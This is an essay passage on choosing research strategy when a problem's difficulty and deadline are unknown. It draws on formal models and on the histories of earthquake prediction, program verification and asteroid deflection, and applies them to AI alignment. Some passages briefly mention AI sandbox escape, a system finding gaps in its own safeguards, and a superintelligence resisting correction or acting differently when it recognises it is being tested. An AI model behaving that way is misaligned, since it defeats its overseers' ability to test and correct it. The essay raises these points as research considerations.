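People rarely know the deadline, and planning around the average can mislead them. Suppose the harm will arrive in either 3 years or 20, with even odds. Starting now gives a 39% chance of solving a solvable problem in time. Preparing first gives 45%, even though it achieves nothing if the harm arrives in 3 years. Irving's estimates of when AI will surpass its supervisors are spread about as widely, so someone who gives the longer period real weight can have a good case for preparation. But this result assumes that five years of training triples the rate, which is generous. If training only doubled it, the chance would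 be 39% either way, with preparation very slightly ahead. The calculation also assumes that direct work teaches the team nothing, whereas Muehlhauser argued that it teaches a great deal. The calculation includes only one of Ord's factors, the gain from better tools and skills.

### A bad idea or a hard problem

When an attempt fails, the approach may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the problem harder than expected. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out what a researcher should do without knowing which is true. In the model, thinking of a new approach has a cost, and each approach has the same chance of being valid. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a rate that depends on whether the whole problem is easy or hard, which the researcher also doesn't know.

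A researcher who knew the difficulty would do best to give each approach a fixed amount of work and then drop it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, it is better to return to earlier approaches. The researcher works on one approach for a while, then gives a new one the same amount of work. If both fail, the researcher goes back to the first and divides further effort between the two before thinking of a third. This cycle repeats with each new approach, and all of them get more work as the list grows.

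Failure on one approach changes what a researcher should infer from failure on another. In one of Wu's examples, three-quarters of approaches are valid, the problem has an even chance of being hard, and a valid approach takes twice as long on average if the problem is hard. The researcher leaves the first approach after 1.06 units of time. By then, Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the approach was valid and a 60% chance that the problem is hard. After the same amount of failed work on a second approach, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach was valid also rises, from 41% to 43%, because difficulty is now a more likely explanation for its failure. The researcher then works briefly on both and begins a third approach at 2.25 units.

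The old approach's expected rate of success falls because the problem now looks harder. But the problem would be just as hard for a new approach, and the researcher would have to spend effort developing it.

Wu also finds that if even a hard problem is solvable, the researcher should keep developing new approaches forever. After a very long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the difficulty, so the researcher's estimate of it gradually returns to its starting value, and a new approach looks worthwhile again. If "hard" means impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying. Even then, the researcher keeps working on the old ones, but only because the model includes no penalty for that work.

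In alignment, this is a reason not to treat an abandoned programme as refuted. When Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in MIRI's research directions of 2017 to 2020, they could not be sure whether the directions were bad or the problem was just very hard. If other people's methods also stall, the second explanation becomes more likely, and some of the old directions may be worth revisiting. That requires somebody who has kept good records or still understands the work. Better tools, which Wu's model leaves out, would be another reason to revisit them.

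Wu also considers an entrepreneur who bears the cost of developing new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few. Safety researchers are in a more extreme position, because they would have to learn a new field at their own expense, while nearly all the benefit of a solution would go to other people. A funder who wants researchers to try more approaches may have to pay for the months in which they change direction and publish nothing.

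### How much tractability can vary

The box also limits how far problems can differ in tractability, if its assumptions hold. Thomas Kwa argued this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). He was responding to a common kind of argument in which Amy says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, and Bernard replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B still deserves a good deal of money.

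Kwa's baseline is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are easier than that. A doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely find important, neglected problems that easy. So most problems fall within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range, and Bernard's claim is much stronger than he realises.

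The argument needs three assumptions: returns are roughly logarithmic, the problem is solvable in theory, and somebody has a plan of attack.

Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Kwa points out that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, as one would expect if each doubling of effort solved the same share. Cotton-Barratt collected examples from other fields and described simple processes that would produce the pattern. Mathematical conjectures are a favourable sample, though, because people tend to write down the ones they hope to prove.

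For a single problem, as a reader pointed out under Kwa's essay, the logarithm mainly reflects ignorance, and anyone who knows more should use what they know. When Covid appeared, raising the vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because distributing vaccines to billions of people would cost far more than that. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. A safety problem can also have a minimum cost. If every chemical plant in a country needs a new valve, nobody can solve the problem for less than the price of the valves.

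Another reader doubted that the range applies to very neglected problems, where there may be nothing to spend money on. They had looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it. A problem may also be neglected because other people looked at it and found it intractable.

For alignment, the weakest assumption is that there is a plan of attack. One of Kwa's readers mentioned that MIRI at the time saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the problem. If that is right, the field has not yet put in the minimum effort at which a solution becomes possible. Cotton-Barratt's formula allows for this with a separate factor, which can reduce tractability to almost nothing if success is implausible at the present level of effort. Suppose no solution is possible in under 10,000 researcher-years and the field has spent 1,000. Doubling the effort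 would then have no chance of success, but the failure so far would not be evidence that the problem is unsolvable, since the first 1,000 researcher-years would have failed in any case. Work that lowers the minimum, such as developing better concepts and instruments, would help at that point.

### Invented numbers

An obvious objection is that *x*, *y* and *p* are guesses. One way to answer it is to vary them and see how much the result changes. The table does this for the earlier problem that has resisted 1,000 researcher-years of work.

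| Guess | Chance it is still solvable | Chance that doubling the effort solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33% | 5.0% |
| Highest difficulty 100 times greater | 40% | 3.0% |
| Lowest difficulty 10 times greater | 40% | 6.0% |
| 90% chance of being solvable at the start | 82% | 12% |
| 5% chance of being solvable at the start | 2.6% | 0.4% |

A hundredfold mistake about the highest difficulty changes the answer by less than a factor of two, because the formula uses the logarithm of that difficulty. When *p* is small, a mistake about solvability changes the answer almost proportionally. Limited time for improving these guesses is therefore better spent on whether the problem is solvable, which is another argument for funding research into impossibility proofs.

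Taking a logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the estimated difficulty, but not of errors in the value of a solution or the amount of work already under way. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt tried his method on medicine to stop ageing. He thought ten times the historical effort would be too little for a 20% chance of success and 10,000 times would be more than enough, so he settled on 300 times. Choosing either extreme would have changed the result by a factor of about two and a half at most. But he said his figure for current spending, $1 billion a year, could be ten times too high or too low. His earlier estimate, made for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable.

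With errors that large, these models cannot rank two causes whose scores differ by a factor of ten. They are still useful for spotting bad arguments. For example, someone who claims that 1,000 failed researcher-years prove a problem hopeless must have been confident beforehand either that it was unsolvable or that it would be easy.

### What the effort could do elsewhere

A project with a positive expected value can still be a poor choice if the researchers could do more good elsewhere. The cost *c* in the stopping rule should therefore include the value of the best alternative use of their time, which for able people may be far more than their salaries. In the earlier example, a solution was worth 1,000 times the project's yearly cost, which justified 78 years of work. If the team's work elsewhere would be worth five times what it costs to employ them, the solution is worth only 200 times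 the true yearly cost, and the team should stop after about 44 years.

Funders can also delay spending their money. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research today with investing it for a year first. If a solution would bring a steady yearly benefit, and there is at least an even chance of finding it before total spending reaches a thousand times its present level, then at 3% interest the funder should keep spending on research until the total is about twice the yearly benefit. Beyond that point, investing the money is better.

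Other people's work matters too, because someone else may solve the problem anyway. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar then brings the solution forward. If a solution is worth *B* a year, current spending is *R* a year, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*, the benefit of an extra dollar is roughly

*pB* / (*R* ln(*y*/*z*)).

For nuclear fusion, he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the effort so far. That comes to about $22 of benefit per dollar.

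This formula is a poor fit for a safety problem with a deadline, because the total effort by that date is what matters. Suppose a field has spent 1,000 researcher-years and will reach 10,000 before the harm is expected. In the box example, one more researcher-year today has about a 1 in 138,000 chance of making the difference, because it will probably just add one to a large total. If nobody else were going to work on the problem, the chance would be 1 in 14,000. A researcher who expects a field to grow quickly should therefore look for work that makes later researchers more productive or that they are unlikely to do.

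### Progress that comes in pieces

The models treat a problem as wholly unsolved until somebody solves it. Cotton-Barratt told a reader that this is "not always a good model", and for many safety problems it clearly isn't. Anthropic's measures against sandbox escape, for instance, have made it much rarer without ending it. If half a solution prevents a quarter of the harm, work on a problem does some good even if nobody finishes it, and people who follow the stopping rule will quit too early.

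Partial progress can also mislead. The Global Priorities Project essay notes that one sub-problem may account for nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others hardly helps. A team that has solved nine of ten sub-problems may think it is 90% finished when almost all the work remains.

The models also assume that people would recognise a solution if they had one, which matters more for alignment than for most problems. Fusion researchers would notice a working reactor, but alignment researchers still lack an agreed test, so "no success in 1,000 years of work" could mean that nobody has found a solution, or that somebody has and nobody can tell. The lack of success is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. A mistaken announcement of success would be much worse than either possibility, because people would act on it. The models therefore understate the value of work on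 tests, which makes every other researcher's results more informative.

### Huge stakes and tiny chances

In all these formulas, a large enough prize can make up for even the smallest chance of success. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year, its problem has a one in ten million chance of being solvable, and a solution would prevent a harm valued at a million billion dollars. With *r* = 0.05, the first year of work has an expected benefit of $5 million, and under the stopping rule work should continue for 32 years. People who work on human extinction often deal with stakes of this size, and critics worry that such stakes could justify almost anything. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post suggested that the value of a solution might be nearly infinite in these cases, and Cotton-Barratt replied that comparing them with other good causes would require some extra tools.

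Much of the worry that high stakes could justify working on a long shot goes away when the alternatives address the same harm. A project with a one in a hundred chance of being about a solvable problem is 100,000 times better than an otherwise identical project with a one in ten million chance, however large the harm is. High stakes are a reason to look for the option that reduces the risk most, which may well be holding back rather than research.

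Estimates of tiny probabilities are very unreliable. Nobody can tell one chance in ten million from one in ten billion by introspection, and a project with a minuscule chance of preventing a disaster may have a similar chance of causing one. If we don't know whether a project would help or harm, higher stakes only make its expected value more uncertain. One of Kwa's readers cited Muehlhauser's remark that almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

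Despite these replies, if the stakes are high enough, the formulas still imply that people who have funded all the good options should fund the long shots too, at the expense of everything else they care about. One remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold, though a threshold makes more sense for the project as a whole than for one person's share of it. In the box example, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years has a 5% chance of success, and each added year contributes about 1 in 20,000. If everyone ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody would do any of the work, and society would lose a 5% chance of preventing a disaster. Judged as a whole, alignment research is a long shot only for someone who is already nearly certain that the problem is unsolvable, or that no feasible amount of work would be enough.

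## What happened with earthquakes, software errors and asteroids

The effort models use invented numbers, so this section looks at problems whose histories people can check. People recognised the dangers of earthquakes, software errors and asteroid impacts decades before they had a solution, and had to decide what to do in the meantime. These three cases, chosen because their histories are well known, can show how early work ends up helping or being wasted, but not how often, because people seldom write the history of a problem they dropped.

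The useful questions about each case are what people lacked at first, what they did in the meantime, whether anyone later used the early work, and whether there was a deadline.

### Predicting earthquakes

Seismologists in the 1970s hoped to find a precursor, a sign that regularly comes before a large earthquake and seldom appears otherwise. They hadn't found one, but the village of Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in California, looked like a good place to search. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast with 95% confidence that another, of magnitude 5.5 to 6, would strike before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council approved, and an important reason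 for setting up a major monitoring study there.

In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake raised the Parkfield experiment to its highest level of alert. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, report that the public warning gave a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, but none came. This was weak evidence against the method, since a correct 37% forecast fails 63% of the time. The forecast period then ended without a magnitude 6 earthquake, which was stronger evidence because Bakun and Lindh had given that outcome only a 5% chance. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake occurred on 28 September 2004.

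*Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), says the 2004 earthquake fulfilled some elements of the forecast but not all. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction, and that a simple model without any special pattern would have led people to expect such an earthquake anyway. For example, if earthquakes of this size struck Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, any 20-year period would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one, so an earthquake that eventually occurs is weak evidence for the forecast.

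The instruments were more useful than the forecast that led to their installation. They recorded the ground before, during and after the 2004 earthquake, which *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* counts as the success of a two-decade experiment. They found no obvious precursor. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), Bakun, who had made the original forecast, and 18 co-authors therefore recommend better models of where the ground will shake damagingly and how hard.

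By then some seismologists had concluded that no amount of monitoring would help. In *Earthquakes cannot be predicted*, Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued that any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one, and that whether it does depends on details of conditions inside the Earth too fine to measure. In an opinion piece for the Seismological Society of America (1997), Robert Geller added that these details matter over a large volume of rock, not only next to the fault. If so, a denser network of instruments at Parkfield would not have solved the problem.

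In *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997), an exchange in the journal *Science*, a critic replied that researchers should keep studying how rock prepares to rupture and keep testing claims of prediction statistically. This conflicts with Geller and his colleagues' argument less than the titles suggest. They had offered a theory of how faults behave, not a proof, so researchers had to keep measuring to find out whether it was right. That was a good reason to study faults, but not to promise the public earthquake warnings.

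Japan had promised to predict a major earthquake. In the mid-1970s, researchers argued from the spacing of past earthquakes that a magnitude 8 earthquake was about to strike the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo. From 1977 the Japan Meteorological Agency watched for it with strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of rock. The agency hoped to catch "pre-slip", a slow slide of the fault before the main rupture (Kamaya 2019, *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*). Under a 1978 law, according to Geller's critical history of the programme, the prime minister would respond to a precursor by announcing that the earthquake would hit within three days.

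No prime minister ever made the announcement. Earthquakes devastated Kobe in 1995 and the northeast coast in 2011, both outside the area the system monitored. In August 2017 a government committee concluded that it was difficult to predict an earthquake's time, place and size with high certainty. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) describes how the government replaced its "deterministic" prediction programme with openly "uncertain" information about the Nankai Trough, the longer undersea zone that includes Tokai. In the new notices, the government tells people only that a great earthquake is more likely than usual.

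Japan issues the notices because great earthquakes in the Nankai Trough can come in pairs. Its Cabinet Office cites a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in 1944 and a magnitude 8.4 one in 1946, in neighbouring parts of the trough. In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake on the trough's edge, the government issued its first megaquake advisory and asked residents to review their evacuation plans. Reuters' *Japan ends megaquake advisory on Nankai Trough disasters* (2024) reports that the government withdrew the advisory a week later, having seen nothing abnormal.

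### Living with earthquakes nobody can predict

People want earthquake predictions so that they can leave buildings before an earthquake makes them collapse. If the buildings can withstand the earthquake, people have much less need for a prediction. Japan tightened its building code in 1981, and buildings that met the new code did far better in the Kobe earthquake than older ones.

Engineers need to know how strong a building has to be, and hazard maps provide this. Seismologists make these maps by combining the long-run rate of earthquakes on each known fault with estimates of how shaking fades with distance. For each place, a map might show the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Seismologists can estimate the long-run rate of earthquakes on a fault fairly well without being able to predict when the next one will come.

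Earthquake early warning systems can send an alert only after an earthquake has begun. The rupturing rock sends out fast waves, which travel at around 6 kilometres per second and do little damage, and more destructive waves, which travel at around 3.5. Suppose a sensor is 12 kilometres from the source and a city is 105 kilometres away. The fast waves reach the sensor after 2 seconds, and the destructive waves reach the city after 30. If the system takes 5 seconds to recognise the earthquake and send an alert, people in the city have 23 seconds of warning. That is long enough to get under a table or start braking a train, but far too short to evacuate a tower block. Places close to the source get no warning. Japan began sending these alerts to the public in 2007, and California in 2019.

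These measures have met much of the need, but only where people have applied them. In February 2023, earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, where many of the buildings that fell did not meet the building code in force. Engineers knew how to prevent those collapses, so the victims had needed buildings that met the code more than they had needed better prediction research.

Preparing for the wrong earthquake also had some value. According to Government Technology, Shizuoka became the most "quake-ready" prefecture in Japan while it waited for the Tokai earthquake, though its residents were showing signs of complacency after 44 years without one. Strong buildings and practised evacuations work whichever fault ruptures. Officials can also still use the strainmeters to watch the trough for abnormal movement after a large earthquake.

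Machine learning has so far improved the detection of earthquakes more than their prediction. Neural networks find many small earthquakes in old recordings that earlier methods missed, giving researchers much fuller catalogues. Samuel Stockman and colleagues at the University of Bristol tested whether neural networks could use such catalogues to forecast better than ETAS, a statistical model from the 1980s in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. By 2025, the networks had not beaten ETAS in the group's California benchmark. Both kinds of model forecast rates of earthquakes, not individual ones. If Geller and his colleagues are right, the obstacle is missing measurements, which the AI systems of 2026 can't recover even though they are far better at mathematics than those networks.

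Earthquake prediction never had a single deadline. Faults rupture at different times, which nobody knows in advance, and survivors rebuild after each earthquake. Steady, partial progress is therefore valuable, because a building code that comes too late for one earthquake will be in time for a later one.

### Proving programs correct

Programmers usually look for errors by testing, and testing can cover only a tiny share of what might happen. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, so nobody could try them all. From the late 1960s many computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct instead, since one proof can cover every input. (Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but it allows a proof about a particular one.)

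The most famous attack on the hope of proving programs correct came in 1979 from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, used it and found it consistent with what they know. A proof about a program, they said, would be thousands of lines of tedious detail that nobody would want to read, so it would never go through this process. They pointed to Bertrand Russell, who showed that ordinary mathematics could in principle be reduced to formal steps, but needed three enormous volumes to get through elementary facts.

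They had three further objections. Programs lack continuity, so a tiny change can completely alter a program's behaviour, whereas making a beam slightly thinner usually weakens a bridge only slightly. Programs also change constantly, and each change can invalidate the proof. Finally, a real program's specification, the precise statement of what it should do, is itself very complicated. In a 1977 version of the paper, DeMillo and colleagues wrote that verification, as much of the field then saw it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

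The journal printed a batch of replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who also wrote a *Letter to the Editor*, thought the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions from them. He complained that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting a completely unrealistic version of it, which only the most naive enthusiasts supported, though he admitted there were quite a few of them. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, returned to the question forty years later, after Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of classics and one of his colleagues objected that it went too far.

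The objection about readers turned out to be the weakest, because a computer can check proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built a proof assistant called LCF in which only a small core of code could declare something a theorem. The rest of the program could be large, complex and full of bugs, and the worst it could do was fail to find a proof. People therefore had to trust only the core, which was short enough to inspect. Later proof assistants, including Isabelle, Coq and Lean, also rely on a small trusted checker. They took decades to develop, and for much of that time they were of little use to people writing ordinary software.

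### What the seL4 kernel took

In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues in Sydney finished a correctness proof for a complete operating system kernel, seL4. A kernel controls a computer's memory and determines which programs can exchange data, so an error in it can undermine everything else the computer runs. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed design, then the C code. They used Isabelle to prove that the code can do only what the detailed design allows, and that the design can do only what the specification allows.

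The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C, and it exposed 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. About nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries. The team estimated that a similar project could reuse them and finish its proof in about six person-years.

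Part of the 1979 argument survived, because verifying large programs remained impractical. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. Verifying it at seL4's rate per line would take roughly 70,000 person-years, and programmers change it every day. Verification therefore spread only to small programs whose failure would be very damaging. Engineers made it more useful by building larger systems around a small verified part. In the mid-2010s an American military research project put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one of the less important programs on board, but they could not reach the flight controls.

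While proof tools matured, the software industry went on selling unverified programs and relied on testing, code review, repairs after release and independent safeguards. Independent safeguards mattered most where errors could kill. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Earlier models had mechanical interlocks that would have blocked such doses, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Patients needed those interlocks far more than a proof that the software was correct.

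### What AI-written proofs change

AI is now removing the main obstacle, labour. In mathematics, AI systems already write long computer-checked proofs for perhaps a few hundred dollars each. Proofs about programs are a natural next use, since a checker rejects a wrong attempt at once and the system can try again. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs and prove that they met given formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of built-in proof automation, and on 27% in Lean. Most of these programs were much smaller than a kernel, but the models of 2026 are far stronger. Cheap proofs would also weaken the objection that code keeps changing, because an AI system could repair the proof after each edit.

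A proof still covers only what its specification covers. Suppose a specification requires a program to take a list of numbers and return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers. A person has to notice the omission, since checking the proof won't reveal it. Sorting is easy to specify completely, but nobody has an exact specification for a fair loan decision or sound medical advice. De Millo and his co-authors were right that specifications would be hard, and as proofs become easier to produce, specifications make up a larger share of the remaining work.

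The 2009 proof of seL4 also assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and startup code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer had to assume the compiler was correct. But in 2018 the Spectre and Meltdown flaws showed that programs could steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes over certain operations, and a proof that doesn't cover timing can't rule out such attacks.

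Much of the early work on software correctness proved useful about thirty years later, after a good deal of ridicule. The field could wait that long because it had no common deadline. Individual products did have deadlines, and tools that were ready in 2009 were no help to anyone who had to ship a medical device in 1985.

### Finding asteroids before anyone could move one

Asteroid surveys began in the early 1970s, when nobody had a tested way to deflect an asteroid. *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) traces them to a small telescope on Mount Palomar in California. The US Congress then asked NASA to study how to search much faster. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) reports the study's conclusion that if a survey found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, people would generally have at least several decades to act. The *Proceedings of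 the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* record that another NASA meeting, at Los Alamos in January 1992, discussed how to inspect, deflect or destroy such an asteroid, thirty years before anyone tried to deflect one.

NASA's study had proposed six new telescopes for about $50 million, plus $10 to $15 million a year to run them. Nobody built them as planned. Interest rose in July 1994, when fragments of a comet crashed into Jupiter. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, mostly using old, little-used telescopes that engineers had refurbished.

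The surveys reduced the danger even without a means of deflection. Before them, any of the large asteroids might have been heading for the Earth. Astronomers have now found over 90% of them, and Landis and colleagues note that no known object is on a collision course. The surveys thus showed that most of the large asteroids did not need to be deflected.

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, by 2020. NASA missed the date by a wide margin. The chairman of a House subcommittee said at a hearing that about 44% had been found, the space journalist Leonard David reported. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society told ABC News, in *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), that NASA missed the goal mainly because telescopes weren't sensitive enough. NASA is building a space telescope,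 NEO Surveyor, to find these objects, and The Space Review expects it to launch between the autumn of 2027 and June 2028. The Washington Times (2026) reports that tight funding had already delayed the launch from 2026.

The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes has still grown quickly. Astronomers knew of about 1,000 at the start of the century, 15,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2022 (Todd, 2026, *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*). ESA's NEO Coordination Centre counted 43,227 in its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), though discoveries in 2026 are a few hundred behind those in 2025.

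### Hitting one on purpose

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its 580-kilogram DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 151 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos, and neither threatens the Earth. The pair suited the test well because telescopes can time Dimorphos's orbit. NASA had decided beforehand to count the test as a success if the orbital period changed by at least 73 seconds. Two weeks after the impact, NASA (2022) announced that the period had shortened from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes, a change of 32 minutes, give or take two. Later measurements put the change at 33 minutes.

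The change was so large because the crash threw out rock, and the recoil pushed the asteroid further. If a spacecraft of mass *m* hits an asteroid of mass *M* at speed *U*, the asteroid's speed changes by roughly

Δ*v* = β*mU*/*M*,

where β is 1 if the asteroid simply absorbs the spacecraft and higher if debris flies backwards. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a change of about 2.7 millimetres per second and a β of about 3.6, on an assumed density for the rock. Without the recoil, the same crash would have managed only about 0.75 millimetres per second. In March 2026, NASA reported that the crash had also slightly changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, with a β of about two for the pair as a whole.

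Such a small push is useful only if it comes early. A push along the direction of travel also changes how long an asteroid takes to go round the Sun, so over many orbits its position shifts by about 3Δ*v* × *t* after a time *t*. Suppose an asteroid like Dimorphos, orbiting the Sun alone, were heading for the centre of the Earth. It would have to shift by at least the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 2.7 millimetres per second, that takes about 25 years. With two years' warning, the same push would shift it by only about 500 kilometres, and it would still hit. (Earth's gravity, which this leaves out, makes the task somewhat harder.)

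Doubling the warning time halves the push engineers need, so the surveys that began fifty years before DART were already half of the solution. Much remains to be done, because a spacecraft like DART would barely affect an asteroid a kilometre across, which has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026 to find out what the crash had done. Scientists had argued over whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no change at all. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that a crater the size of a sports stadium has flattened one whole face, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did before. Dimorphos used to keep one side towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, but now it tumbles. Hundreds of unexpected boulders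 also surround the two asteroids, and the mission team will have to allow for them as the spacecraft moves closer.

DART succeeded, but no one could say in advance how well it would work. Before the crash, modellers had allowed β to be anything from 1 to 5. Engineers planning a real deflection with that much uncertainty would have to send enough spacecraft for the worst case, and the recoil from a different kind of asteroid might be weaker. Hera is due to take sharper pictures in December. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that it is also due to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will help to study the asteroid's interior. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) calls this investigation critical to judging how reliable the technique is.

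The next large asteroid impact set a deadline in principle, but its date was unknown and almost certainly distant. Few other safety problems allow so much time. Asteroids a kilometre across hit the Earth roughly once in half a million years, so the chance of such an impact in the thirty years between the Los Alamos workshop and DART was about 1 in 17,000, before allowing for what the surveys had ruled out.

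### When a second attempt is possible

Much of the early work that lasted was useful even if its original aim failed. Parkfield's instruments recorded an earthquake even though it did not come when forecast, Shizuoka's preparations would help in any earthquake, and knowing asteroids' orbits was useful before anyone could change them. The proof tools were riskier, since they would have been of little use to engineers if they had never become practical.

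| | Earthquakes | Software errors | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lacked | A reliable precursor | Affordable proofs and exact specifications | Known orbits and a tested way to change them |
| What they did meanwhile | Strengthened buildings, mapped hazards, built early warning | Tested, repaired and added independent safeguards | Searched the sky |
| Whether early work was useful later | Yes, mostly for purposes other than prediction | Yes, after about thirty years | Yes, as warning time |
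| Deadline | An unknown date for each fault | One for each product | Unknown, probably distant |

In all three cases people could also learn from failure, which is the biggest difference from a hazard that allows no second attempt. An earthquake can kill tens of thousands of people, but engineers survive to examine the ruins and improve building codes. They only had to build things that would withstand earthquakes, not prevent them. People cannot take that approach to a disaster that nobody would survive.

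Software errors are easier still to recover from, because programmers can usually switch a program off, correct it and restart it. Even after the Therac-25 killed patients, engineers could study the deaths and try again. But software also has attackers, who look for weaknesses that a proof doesn't cover, whereas earthquakes and asteroids don't adapt to people's defences. A system that could find the gaps in its own safeguards would be harder to contain than anything the seL4 team had to consider.

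A large asteroid impact comes closest to a problem that must be solved on the first try, since nobody could repeat a failed deflection after the collision. But NASA could rehearse on a harmless asteroid, which follows the same laws of motion as a dangerous one, and measure the result against a threshold it had set in advance. An early survey could also give engineers decades of warning, enough time to send another spacecraft if the first one missed.

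A superintelligence that resisted correction would offer few of these advantages. Researchers can test their methods on weaker systems, but they don't know whether the results will hold for a stronger one. A system may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which was not a risk in the deflection test on the asteroid Dimorphos.
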